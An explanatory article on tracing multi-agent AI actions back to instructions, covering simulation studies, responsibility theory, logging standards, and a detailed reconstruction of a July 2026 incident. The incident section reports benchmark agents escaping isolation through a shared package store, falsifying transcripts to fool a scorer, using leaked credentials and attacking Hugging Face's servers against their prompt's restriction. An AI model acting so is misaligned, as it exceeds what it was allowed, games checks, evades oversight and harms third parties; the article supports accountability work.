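# Tracing the collective actions of AI agents back to a single instruction

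## What it means to trace a collective action to an instruction

AI agents are programs in which a language model works through a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a terminal or messages. When many agents run at once and can communicate with one another, a goal that a person gives to one of them can lead dozens or hundreds to act together in a way nobody planned. Tracing such an action means working back from the outcome, through records of what the agents read, wrote and did, to find the instruction that started it or to show that no single instruction did. Engineers do this to repair a system, while investigators and courts do it to decide who should be held responsible for the damage.

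One early, harmless case has a known starting point. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) describes a small simulated town of 25 characters, all running on gpt-3.5-turbo, a model then behind ChatGPT. Each character began with a paragraph of description, which the software stored as its first memories. The researchers also gave one character, Isabella Rodriguez of Hobbs Cafe, the intention to hold a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on 14 February. After two simulated days, twelve other characters had heard about the party, and five turned up. Of the seven who were invited but stayed away, three gave a clash as their reason, such as a painter's upcoming show, and four had expressed interest but never put the party into their plans for the day. "Heard" and "invited" are shorthand, as Park and colleagues say of their own wording, since the characters produce text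 and the game turns it into actions.

The researchers got the figure of twelve by interviewing every character at the end, asking whether it knew of a party, and marking the answer yes or no. For each yes, they searched the character's memory stream, a time-stamped list in plain English of what it had observed, concluded and planned, for the dialogue in which the character had heard about the party. They found it in every case. The stored record is better evidence than the interview, because an agent's account of its own past is itself generated text and can be false. When the characters were asked whether they knew one another, 6 of 453 answers were made up. One character, Tom, said in a single answer that he needed to discuss the mayoral election with Isabella at the party and that he was not sure there was a party.

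Even in this simple case, the action had more than one origin. The paper's abstract describes the party as starting from "a single user-specified notion", but the researchers had also written a crush on Klaus into their description of Maria, a friend of Isabella's. Maria asked Klaus to the party, and he was one of the five who came. In his interview, though, Klaus said Isabella had invited him. Both may have invited him, so anyone asking why he was in the café at five o'clock has to consider two messages and two planted ideas. The model's training to follow instructions may also have had an influence. Park and colleagues suspected that it had made all the characters too cooperative, and Isabella herself rarely said no to a suggestion.

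*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) treats the party experiment as a micro-scale world in which the agents shared cooperative goals, and discusses it alongside a later simulation with 10,000 agents. Park and colleagues owned every record of the party, knew every participant and had written the instruction themselves, but investigators of real incidents are not in that position.

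### The terms

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework for the Australian government, distinguishes an agent by its loop, in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result and repeats. A chatbot that answers once and stops is not an agent in this sense.

An agent's *principal* is the person or organisation whose goal the agent is meant to pursue. Reid and colleagues add to their definition that the agent's actions are ultimately attributed to the principal. It is safer to leave this out, because an investigation may have to find out who the actions should be attributed to. The *operator* is the person or firm that runs the agent and holds its account. The principal and the operator are often the same, but when a travel firm runs a booking agent for a customer, the customer is the principal and the firm is the operator.

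People easily confuse who runs an agent with whose goal it serves. Moltbook, a public forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, claimed to have 1.5 million of them. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found roughly 17,000 human accounts operating them all. Reid and colleagues give the same figure as a count of human principals, but an account shows only who runs an agent.

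An *instruction* is any text that sets an agent a goal or limits how it may pursue one. It can be a typed request, a standing configuration file or, as with Isabella, a memory that somebody wrote into the agent. A message from another agent can also be an instruction if the agent that reads it takes up the goal. The *originating instruction* is the earliest one without which the collective action would not have happened as it did. A *shared channel* is any place that several agents can write to and read from, such as a forum, a file store or a wiki, even if nobody intended it for conversation.

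### Delegation and recruitment

Delegation is one of two ways in which agents come to act together. In delegation, one agent hands a task to another that somebody set up to accept it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) argues that authority, responsibility and accountability should pass along with the task, and that the parties' roles should be clear. If A delegates to B and B to C, an investigator who starts at C can trace the task back to B, then to A, and then to the person who instructed A. The paper warns that an agent which carries out any request short of an outright violation will pass small misunderstandings down the chain, and that longer chains make this worse. The investigator can still trace the task back to its source even if the instruction was distorted along the way.

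In *recruitment*, an agent enlists others that nobody assigned to help it. Isabella's party was an example, because no character had the job of attending or of hanging decorations. Maria hung them because Isabella asked. Much of the existing analysis omits such cases. For instance, *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) applies principal-agent theory to groups of agents, with tasks passing from a principal through an orchestrating agent to teams, but covers only systems whose roles are fixed before the start.

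Recruitment in the simulated town was easy to trace because it happened in conversation. Each conversation had a speaker and a listener, and the listener's memory recorded it. Recruitment through a shared channel is much harder to trace. The agent that posts a message may not know which agents will read it, and it has no authority over any of them. Each reader has its own principal, who asked for something else. An investigator who follows a recruited agent's chain of command therefore reaches a person who never heard of the joint project, and the agent that started the project isn't in that chain. The post shows who wrote it, but reading it may leave no record, and an agent that acted on one post may have read fifty. On Moltbook, several of those fifty could have prompted the action. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that 18.4% of posts there contained language inducing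 readers to act.

Investigators can then trace only influence, meaning which output reached which agent and what that agent did next. This was the situation in the main case of recent years, the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated from one another found an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them went on to join the attack. Recruited agents also began handing tasks to one another. Such a group has chains of command, but no human put the agent at the top in charge.

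### Four questions in one

Tracing a collective action to an instruction may lead someone to ask who is responsible. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of "responsibility", borrowed from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, which apply to agents roughly as follows.

- *What caused it?* Being one cause among several is enough. It need not be the most important one.
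- *Whose agent was it?* Porter and colleagues speak here of role-responsibility, the tasks and duties that go with a position. With agents, one has to know who ran the agent, and for whom, before one can say what those duties were.
- *Who deserves blame?* This takes a person or institution that could have acted otherwise, could have foreseen the result, and fell short of the care owed to others.
- *Who is legally liable?* The law sets its own conditions, which vary with the type of claim.

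On their account, an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but it cannot bear blame or liability, so the answers to the last two questions are always people or institutions.

A made-up case shows how much the answers can differ. A tenant tells her agent to get her boiler repaired this week. The agent posts on a forum for agents, asking readers to press the repair company. Forty agents join in, and one of them, run by a bookkeeper, sends 90% of the requests. In the evening, the repair company writes to the forum's night manager and asks him to take the post down. He understands the message but leaves the post up because it is drawing visitors. By dawn, the company's booking system has failed.

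The failure had many causes, but the tenant gave the earliest instruction without which it would not have happened. The bookkeeper's agent did most of the damage. The night manager seems most to blame, because nobody else knew what was going on and could have stopped it. The firm that owns the forum may well have to pay, since the law can hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong. An investigator who reports only that the tenant's instruction started the failure would be telling the truth, but the report could ruin the tenant when someone else was more to blame.

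Porter and colleagues list causal responsibility as a necessary condition of legal liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), which works with the same four senses of responsibility, notes that one can be vicariously responsible without having contributed causally. The two claims are compatible if liability requires that somebody's conduct caused the harm, but not always the conduct of the party held liable.

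People without training seem to decide whom they can blame and let that influence their judgment of what caused what. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants considered cases where a human instructs an AI to hack bank accounts for profit, or an AI instructs a human to, and the other does it. In the versions labelled low-agency, participants rated the human as more of a cause than the AI, more to blame and better able to foresee the outcome, whether the human had given the order or carried it out. If participants had judged cause only by position in the chain, swapping the roles should have changed the causal rating.

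### The order of work

The task falls into seven steps.

1. **Fix the outcome to be explained.** "The party took place" and "Klaus came to the party" are different outcomes, and Maria's crush bears far more on the second.
2. **Collect the records.** These are chiefly the agents' transcripts (the stored record of each agent's inputs, reasoning and actions) and whatever the shared channels kept. Reid and colleagues point out that in a multi-agent task there is often no single record that holds the whole picture.
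3. **Identify the operators.** This comes before any diagram because accounts that look independent may have one hand behind them. On Moltbook Li found four accounts producing 32% of all comments, with timing coordinated to under a second.
4. **Draw the influence graph.** Its points are agents' actions, and an arrow runs wherever the output of one action reached another agent. Park and colleagues drew a simple relative of it for the party invitation, with characters as the points. An arrow shows that a message arrived. It does not show that the message made any difference.
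5. **Test causes.** The basic test asks whether the outcome would have occurred without the instruction.
6. **Divide responsibility** among those who contributed.
7. **Apply the law.**

The steps can be taken in a different order. Porter and colleagues begin with causes in their worked example but allow that one could begin with roles. In a lawsuit, the last step affects the first, because the harm to be explained is the one specified in the claim. Still, it helps to test causes before dividing blame, because on their account nobody is morally responsible for something they did not help to cause, and the test therefore narrows down who could be responsible.

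### When there is no single instruction

Sometimes a search for the originating instruction correctly ends without finding one. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of 24 agents play a naming game. At each step the program paired two agents at random and had each pick a letter from a list of ten. Both gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent saw only its own last five rounds, the prompt did not mention a wider group, and nothing rewarded group-wide agreement. The whole group still settled on one letter, by about the fifteenth round in three of the four models.

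Whether anybody instructed this depends on which outcome one fixed in step one. The agents' matching traces back to a prompt that rewarded it, and so to whoever wrote that prompt, but no instruction led them to settle on one particular letter. In two of the models, agents choosing with an empty memory showed no preference that would explain the choice, though the groups still favoured some letters over others. Lee and colleagues describe such collective biases as "untraceable to individual agents".

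Critics objected that the result could equally come from the models' training, which would be a *common cause*, a shared factor that makes agents act alike without influencing one another. The experimenters replied in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that groups came to favour certain letters even when their members at first did not, and that small committed minorities could overturn a settled convention. That is fairly strong evidence of interaction, but the shared model also contributed a bias towards one letter, which appeared once the agents had a history. In a two-letter version of the game, Ashery and colleagues found that agents with a certain history chose M about 85% of the time, while agents with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45% of the time.

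The same distinction matters outside the laboratory. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson distinguishes between misbehaviour that spreads from agent to agent and misbehaviour triggered in many agents at once by something in their shared environment. In the second case, no agent may have recruited another, and a search for the first recruiter will identify whichever agent happened to act first.

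A finding that no single instruction caused the action therefore needs its own evidence, such as proof that several instructions were each necessary or that a shared factor was at work. A blank at the start of the graph isn't enough, because a missing log would leave the same blank. An investigator who has no other evidence should report the origin as unknown. Neither result clears anyone of blame. The night manager, for example, left the post up, regardless of who or what started the flood.

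## Rebuilding the chain of messages: the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an intruder had got into its production systems. Its logs showed much of what the intruder had done. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the company reconstructed more than 17,000 records and attributed the activity to an autonomous system of AI agents, but could not tell which model powered it. Five days after the announcement, OpenAI said the agents were its own, after finding credentials in its files that Hugging Face had already replaced.

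Outsiders also underestimated the number of agents. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts the roughly 700 counted by an independent review with an earlier belief that there were one or two. Tracing the intrusion to those agents, and the agents to whatever set them off, required records that only OpenAI held. Two accounts, both published on 26 August, draw on those records. One is the investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. The other is OpenAI's technical report, which used the investigators' findings, so agreement between the two accounts is weaker confirmation than it looks.

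### The test and the shared store

The agents were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent gets a piece of software with a known weakness and must exploit it to retrieve a hidden string, the flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards for the test to measure the most its models could do. From 7 July it launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in its own sandbox (an isolated virtual computer). About 95% of the agents that later took part in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available.

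The benchmark's creators put the share of tasks with no solution at 30–40%. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, or 22%, that none of its models had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The agents on the board were therefore mostly ones that had failed to solve their tasks on their own. OpenAI also found that agents allowed more reasoning were more likely to end up on the board.

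Every sandbox could reach Artifactory, a store of software packages. Agents could create folders in it and use the folder names to leave short messages for other agents. OpenAI's agents had already left one another notes there during training runs in May. After an outage, OpenAI rebuilt the store on 6 July, which erased the notes. However, the research model behind most of the later activity had been in training while the notes were in use.

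### From a request for help to an attack

One agent, which later named itself PHASEONE10841 after its task, spent hours on the problem and concluded that the specified weakness could not yield the flag. At about 23:00 on 8 July (all times are UTC), it created a folder and used the folder's name to ask for ideas. METR treats this as the first message on the main board. PHASEONE10841 did not know that a smaller board had started elsewhere in the store about five hours earlier.

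OpenAI's table of events puts the first write at 16:01, seven hours earlier. The two times are probably compatible, because PHASEONE10841 discovered it could create folders about seven hours before it used one to ask for help. The 16:01 entry may well be a test folder. If so, an investigator with only the server log would have mistaken a test addressed to nobody for the start of the conversation.

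Three hours after the request, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 did not recognise its own part in this. In its reasoning, it attributed the activity to many agents discovering messaging at the same time, another case of an agent giving a wrong account of its own past.

Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher on the team, wrote in a summary of the investigation that within four hours the agents had a general way to work out the flags without solving the tasks. They could have submitted those flags for full marks. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and their reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained the wrong way. Most of what followed, including the attack, was an attempt to get past this check, which OpenAI's version of the scorer did not perform.

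At about 08:00 on 9 July, PHASEONE10841 found a dataset on Hugging Face that recorded another model's attempts at a similar benchmark. The dataset's owner had to approve each reader, so PHASEONE10841 asked the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials.

Later that morning, a new agent with the same task and a much larger budget introduced itself and asked for PHASEONE10841's notes. PHASEONE10841 replied with a file of findings and unfinished projects. METR calls the new agent PHASEONE[big] because OpenAI redacted part of its name; we call it "the successor" here. The successor set up several lines of research into fooling the scorer and sent out hundreds of assignments, but it does not seem to have prioritized finding Hugging Face credentials.

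Nearly 26 hours after the request, at about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials that users had left exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. METR counts two credentials and OpenAI counts 14. OpenAI's figure seems more likely to be right because its account of this step is more detailed. The chain of messages is the same whichever count is correct.

It is less certain who told 38148c to look. In its reasoning, 38148c mentions that it must report to "MARB", so the investigators infer that the order came from an agent called MARB051. They could not check this because they had left OpenAI's offices by the time they added this episode. Much of the chain depends on the link between the request and the find, but the evidence for the intermediary between them is one line of reasoning.

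For the rest of that day, agents tried to open accounts and asked for access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, and others got no reply. At about 04:40 on 11 July, 38148c got data out of a Hugging Face server that should have been closed to it. An agent called CURRENT did the same and posted the result. MARB051 dropped its current project, posted an alert and made a place on the board for organising the attack.

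Until then about 20% of the agents on the board had taken part, including those that had only looked for credentials. From about 06:00 the share climbed steeply and ended above 90%. At around 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 managed to run commands on Hugging Face's servers and became one of the attack's coordinators. That afternoon roughly 60% of the traffic on the board was about the attack.

The 90% refers to 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began. Of the roughly 1,200 agents that used the board at any time that week, about 700 (58%) joined the attack. Many of the others had presumably stopped running before it began.

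At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, and by early that day all eleven that the analysis had ranked as the main coordinators were gone. METR does not know why, but suspects an outside process killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Six days later, OpenAI received the alert that led it to the agents.

### Matching messages to the agents that wrote and read them

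The investigators had a copy of the board and about 1,300 transcripts. Neither alone is enough for a trace, because the board shows the messages, but only the transcripts show which run posted each one and which other runs read it.

They began by separating messages from everything else in the store. The part that the agents used held about 20 million entries. The agents habitually started each message with "zz", probably because their tool for listing entries sorted them in reverse alphabetical order, and about 1.2 million entries began that way. Most of these were fragments of files that agents had split up to fit. After reassembly, there were about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, plus a few thousand more that were hard to classify, for a total of over 70,000. An OpenAI researcher helped check the remaining 18.8 million entries, which did not look like deliberate communication.

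The investigators next worked out who wrote the messages. The name on a message is poor evidence because any agent could post under any name, and on 13 July one agent admitted to having impersonated another by accident. The investigators therefore had AI agents search the transcripts for the action that created each message they wanted to trace. A match identifies the run that produced the message, whatever name it was posted under. At first METR had not been sure that a name such as PHASEONE10841 referred to the same agent throughout, but the matches showed that names usually did.

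Readers were harder to identify. An agent that listed the board received everything on it, and by the evening of 9 July a single listing ran to 14 megabytes, so the investigators could not assume that an agent had read every message it received. They had a model go through each transcript one context window (the text a model can take in at once) at a time. The model picked out the five most important messages the agent had written and the ten most important it had read, counting a message as read only if the agent then did something with it. Pairing the writes with the reads gives the arrows of an influence graph.

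The resulting database held about 110,000 seemingly distinct messages, well above the number on the board. Some were duplicates, but METR thinks more were messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The total therefore can't be used to estimate the amount of traffic. Because of the limit of ten reads, an agent that drew a little from each of thirty posts will also appear to have drawn on only ten.

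### Putting the actions in order

A message cannot have moved an agent that acted before the message existed, so the arrows need times. The transcripts gave only an approximate start and end for each run. To date the actions in between, the investigators looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for instance by asking its computer for the date, and spread the steps evenly between one such moment and the next. If step $n_1$ took place at time $t_1$ and step $n_2$ at time $t_2$, the estimate for a step $n$ between them is

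$$t(n) = t_1 + \frac{n - n_1}{n_2 - n_1}\,(t_2 - t_1).$$

Suppose an agent saw the clock at 04:00 on its 100th step and at 04:30 on its 160th. Step 120 is a third of the way between them, so its estimated time is 04:10. This method assumes that all steps take equally long, so one slow command in the interval will make the estimate inaccurate.

To test their time estimates, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from neighbouring known times and compared the two. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, nine in ten estimates were within about a minute, and 99.8% were within five minutes. The worst was off by about nine hours. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because the test was possible only where known times lay close together, and the estimates are least reliable where known times are sparse or near the start and end of a run. As a second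 check, OpenAI looked up the exact times of 20 actions. The ten times that the investigators had read from a clock were accurate to within seconds, and the ten they had estimated were accurate to within a few minutes.

That is accurate enough for the main chain, where the links are hours apart. OpenAI's table lists the discovery of the credentials at 09:41, the first data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 and the first command run there at 16:07. Each of these times is within minutes of the one in METR's account.

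The dating is not accurate enough to show which of two late joiners influenced the other. In the busiest hour 100 agents joined, or one every 36 seconds on average, so an error of a minute can reverse the order of two agents that joined close together. One event was dated to before the board existed, although it belonged to a line of work that began on the board. The investigators concluded that the date, the order of the transcript or the classification was wrong.

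### Checking for missing agents

Any trace built from transcripts can end too early if the previous agent's transcript is missing. To find out how likely this was, the investigators randomly sampled 100 messages sent between 7 and 13 July, excluding files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for each message's writer.

It found the exact action for 93 of them. For six more, according to METR's text, it found the agent but not the action. The accompanying table lists seven such cases, so its rows add up to 101 when the one message that nobody could place is included. This slip makes no real difference to the result. In three of these cases, the transcript broke off before the message appeared. In two others, a reset of the agent's sandbox had wiped the relevant part. Both of those messages came from the same agent, which later noted in its reasoning that it was seeing messages of its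 own that it did not remember sending.

The investigators conclude from this that the agents in their set wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages, and that the transcripts hold a little over 90% of those agents' activity on the board. One miss in 100 suggests 99%, but a sample of that size cannot rule out a true miss rate of about 5%, so the sample alone supports "over 95%" better than "well over 95%". A separate estimate, based on how long the resets lasted, put the activity lost to them at 3–4%, which is consistent with these figures.

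The same check had earlier shown that the investigators' transcripts were missing most of the relevant activity. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. Of 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the writers of only three. OpenAI searched again and found six. It then drew 2,000 messages, narrowed them to about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of those. Allowing for matches the search had missed, the first set of transcripts held only about 30% of the relevant activity.

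From 30% of the activity, the investigators could sort the messages by type but could not tell how well organised the agents were. They also mistook "PHASEONE", a word that appeared repeatedly on the board, for a phase of a joint project. It was usually the name of the successor, the agent that had been organising hundreds of others.

They learned this on their third visit, when OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler rule. The new set included every ExploitGym run on either model between 7 and 13 July whose transcript contained the board's address with the "zz" prefix. An investigator who starts from the damage will naturally collect the records of whoever caused it. But a search for signs of intrusion can easily miss a request for ideas or a handover of notes, because neither does any damage.

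Selecting agents by channel has its own weakness, since it misses those that coordinated elsewhere. Some exchanged files through outside services, and some used other parts of Artifactory. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through Artifactory.

### False entries and an unreliable reader

A message that matches a transcript is good evidence only if the transcript is accurate. Many of the agents experimented with falsifying their transcripts because they expected the scorer to read them. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contain results that the agent's commands would not have produced. Every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test, and the reasoning beside it was about fooling the scorer rather than people. The investigators cannot rule out that they missed subtler cases.

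Their automated search missed some false entries, including one by PHASEONE10841, so the transcript at the head of the chain contains at least one. The board kept its own copy of the first message, so that transcript is not the only record of it. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the store, and an agent with those rights might have deleted or changed messages. In the transcripts, METR saw agents try and fail to delete messages, and it thinks material changes are unlikely.

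The other weakness is that an AI model did most of the reading. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), far more than three people could read in six days. They gave most of the work to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, using about $400,000 worth of computing credits. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it summarized a malicious change that an agent had submitted to Hugging Face's code but did not spell out that the change was malicious and its description deceptive. Another time, it overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. METR noticed no deliberate lying but says it might have missed it.

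These faults affect some findings more than others. A person can check whether a message on the board matches an action in a transcript by reading both. Explaining why an agent acted requires interpretation, so the reader's bias matters more there. The investigators also relied on OpenAI to choose the dates and supply the data. OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report, though they state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they say so.

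### Why the agents joined

An agent that read the board might find an order there, or news that suited a goal it already had. The best figures on orders are for the successor, which sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of the work on. The investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received a task that originated with the successor. Because the sample is so small, the true share could be anywhere from about 15% to nearly 50%. Most of the successor's assignments concerned the scorer, so this share measures its general reach over the board, not its part in the attack.

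A survey of the attack covers 100 agents that joined between about 08:00 and 09:00 on 11 July, the busiest hour. GPT-5.6 Sol read their transcripts and labelled the reasons it found in their reasoning, giving each agent as many labels as seemed to apply. The investigators did not have time to check the labels carefully.

| Reason for joining | Agents (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
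| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring because the chance was there | 44 |
| A direct assignment, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software under test | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

Only a quarter of these agents joined even partly because of an assignment, so delegation seems to explain a minority of the joining, at least in that hour. For most of them, the alert was news that somebody had got into Hugging Face, where they thought they might find something they already wanted.

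The figure of 97 seems to reflect a common cause, which explains why the news appealed to almost all the agents. They had the same kind of task, nearly all of them ran on the same model, and they shared a mistaken belief about the scorer, so it is not surprising that they wanted the same thing. But that want had appeared on the board well before the attack, and participation rose sharply only after CURRENT and MARB051 had posted, so the posts explain the timing.

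The reasons agents give can also be vague. METR observes that agents often had no clear idea how the attack would help them and acted on a general hope of finding something interesting. JAN183411 reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had spare budget to help others. One agent that saw the news concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out.

### Which message was the instruction?

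Tracing the attack backwards leads first to 11 July, when JAN183411 and another agent, LILY, divided the attackers into "lanes" and assigned them work. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that other agents took such orders seriously. When JAN183411 asked the others to hold while it prepared its next step, one agent concluded in its reasoning that it had to respect the hold and wait for permission. In another case, an agent paused over running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent posted GO with a six-minute deadline. These orders help explain who did what and when, but they cannot explain why there was an attack, because 38148c had got in before JAN183411 was directing anybody.

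The successor's assignments go back further, to 9 July. METR says the attack grew out of the joint research into the scorer, much of which the successor organised. But the successor took little part in the attack. Once the attack was under way, the successor sent some agents to look for a connection between Hugging Face's systems and the software in their own tests, and it seems to have lost interest when they found none.

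PHASEONE10841's request for credentials is a stronger candidate. It has a known author and an approximate time, it is about Hugging Face, and 38148c's find answered it, though only through an intermediary. But OpenAI reports that late on 8 July, before this request, agents were already asking on the board for evaluation material hosted at Hugging Face. In May, agents in unrelated training runs had used exposed Hugging Face credentials without prompting from PHASEONE10841. Another agent could well have had the same idea. The request also asked only for a way to read one dataset, not for a break-in.

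The first message on the board came earlier in the chain. OpenAI's account of the July board starts with that message: "One agent left a request for help, and others discovered it." Without a board, PHASEONE10841 would have had nobody to ask for credentials. But the board's first message asked for ideas about a single task and did not mention Hugging Face, and the smaller board was already in use.

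The last candidate is the evaluation prompt, the only one that came from people. It contained the goal that the agents were still pursuing on 11 July and an instruction to use only the specified weakness. Some agents understood this restriction. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra".

The prompt is a very strong candidate for the originating instruction, because without it no agent would have been looking for a flag. But it explains little about why some agents reached the board, since OpenAI gave such prompts to tens of thousands of agents and the great majority never did. The difference was largely the task that came with the prompt. PHASEONE10841's task had no solution, and the benchmark's developers had included tasks of that kind by accident.

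## Recording instructions as they pass between agents

The investigators of the July attack had to search about 1,200 transcripts to learn who wrote the messages on the board and who read them. A better log would have let them look up the writers and narrow down the readers. Software engineers have long dealt with a simpler version of this problem, because one click on a website can set off work in dozens of separate programs. They attach a label to the request and have each program pass the label on, so they can trace the request's path afterwards. Several groups are now adapting these labels to AI agents. The labels work well when one agent hands another a task, but they mostly fail when an agent acts on something it happened to read.

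### What a record must hold

A log needs an entry for every step an agent takes so that someone can follow an instruction forward and back. Each entry needs a *trace identifier*, which all the steps of one job share, and a *parent identifier*, which points to the step that led directly to this one. It also needs to record the principal, the text the agent received, the action it took and the time.

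The made-up boiler case can serve as an example, with one agent added. Suppose the tenant's agent, A, leaves the writing to a helper, B, which posts on the forum. The bookkeeper's agent, C, comes across the post while working on something else.

| Entry | Trace | Parent | Agent | Principal | Text received | Action | Time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | T1 | none | A | Tenant | "Get my boiler repaired this week" | Gives B a task | 14:00:05 |
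| 2 | T1 | 1 | B | Tenant | "Get other agents to press the repair company" | Writes post P7 | 14:02:10 |
| 3 | T2 | none | C | Bookkeeper | "Find me cheaper accounting software" | Opens post P7 | 14:39:40 |
| 4 | T2 | 3 | C | Bookkeeper | Post P7: "Please ask this company for an urgent visit" | Sends the company a request | 14:40:02 |

An investigator who starts from the post in entry 2 looks up its parent, entry 1, and finds the tenant's request. To trace forward from entry 1, the investigator searches for every entry that lists 1 as its parent. Both searches need only the identifiers, but the texts show that the tenant asked for a repair and that the idea of pressing the company first appears in what A told B. A log with only the identifiers would make the campaign look like the tenant's idea.

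Entry 4 is harder to trace. Its parent is entry 3, which has no parent, so tracing the identifiers back from the flood of requests ends at a bookkeeper who wanted accounting software. Only the post's number, P7, connects the two traces, and it was recorded only because C's operator chose to log what C opened.

A log of instructions is more reliable if it records the text as the agent received it, because software between two agents may shorten or reformat a message. The log should also record each step's parent identifier, because different operators' clocks may disagree and times alone may put steps in the wrong order.

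### What the existing formats capture

Four formats cover parts of this record. All of them except PROV-AGENT leave out at least one of the fields in the sample.

| Format | Trace | Parent | Principal | Text received | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace Context | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| OpenTelemetry's agent conventions | Yes | Yes | No dedicated field | Only if switched on | Yes |
| PROV-AGENT | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
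| OAuth token exchange | No | Names of earlier actors | Yes | No | No |

The basic label comes from W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a specification by the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets standards for the web. It is a single line that travels with a web request:

`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

The first two digits give the version. The next 32 are the trace identifier, the 16 after that are the parent identifier, and the last two are flags. A program that takes part in the trace keeps the trace identifier, replaces the parent identifier with one for its own step, and sends the line on with its next request. The format has been a finished standard since February 2020. An update W3C's working group proposed in 2023 makes only minor changes, such as a new flag for random trace identifiers.

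Each program describes what it did in a record separate from the label, called a span, which it sends to its operator's log. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, defines common names for the fields in these spans so that different companies' tools can read them. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has fields for an agent's identifier, name and version, the conversation it belongs to and the data source it used. The fields for the agent's instructions and for the messages it received are "Opt-In", so an operator who keeps the defaults will learn that A called B at 14:00:05 but not what A asked for.

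These conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to them in every OpenTelemetry release from v1.37 to v1.41. An earlier design recorded each message as a separate event, so long conversations produced many events that were hard to search. The project moved the AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they were still marked "Development" in August and had no official release. Operators can use them now, but may need to convert this year's logs before next year's tools can read them.

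W3C's *PROV-DM* (2013), a general standard for provenance, records relations between entities (such as files or posts), activities, and agents, meaning any person, organisation or program that bears some responsibility. An activity can have *used* one entity and *generated* another, and one agent can have *acted on behalf of* another. In the boiler case, B's writing generated P7 and C's request used it. PROV would link these two activities directly even though they belong to different traces, which makes it the better format for recording recruitment.

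In PROV, a link showing that someone used one thing and produced another does not prove that the second derives from the first. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint and never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint and produced the painting, but the painting does not derive from that paint. Similarly, C may have opened P7, ignored it, and contacted the company for another reason. PROV has a separate relation for derivation but does not specify how to establish it.

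PROV is older than today's agents and has no standard terms for prompts or model calls. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) adds them. A tool run by an agent is *informed by* one or more model calls, and each call uses a prompt and a particular model and generates a response. To record this, a programmer adds one line of code to each tool and sends the agent's model calls through a wrapper, which stores the prompt and the response. The resulting graph can show where an error entered and which later decisions it affected.

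Souza and colleagues tried the system on a metal 3D-printing process at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, in which an agent chose the settings for each layer and every decision fed into the next. They call the evaluation preliminary, and the live link from the printer's sensors to the simulation was unfinished. Unlike a public forum, the printing process also had known participants, whose tools all reported to one database.

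OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, records who authorised what. A service issues a token that lets the program holding it act for a user. Under *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), from the internet standards body IETF, a program can swap its token for one that names the user, the program now acting and, nested inside, the programs that acted earlier. B's token could name the tenant as the user, B as the current actor and A as the earlier one.

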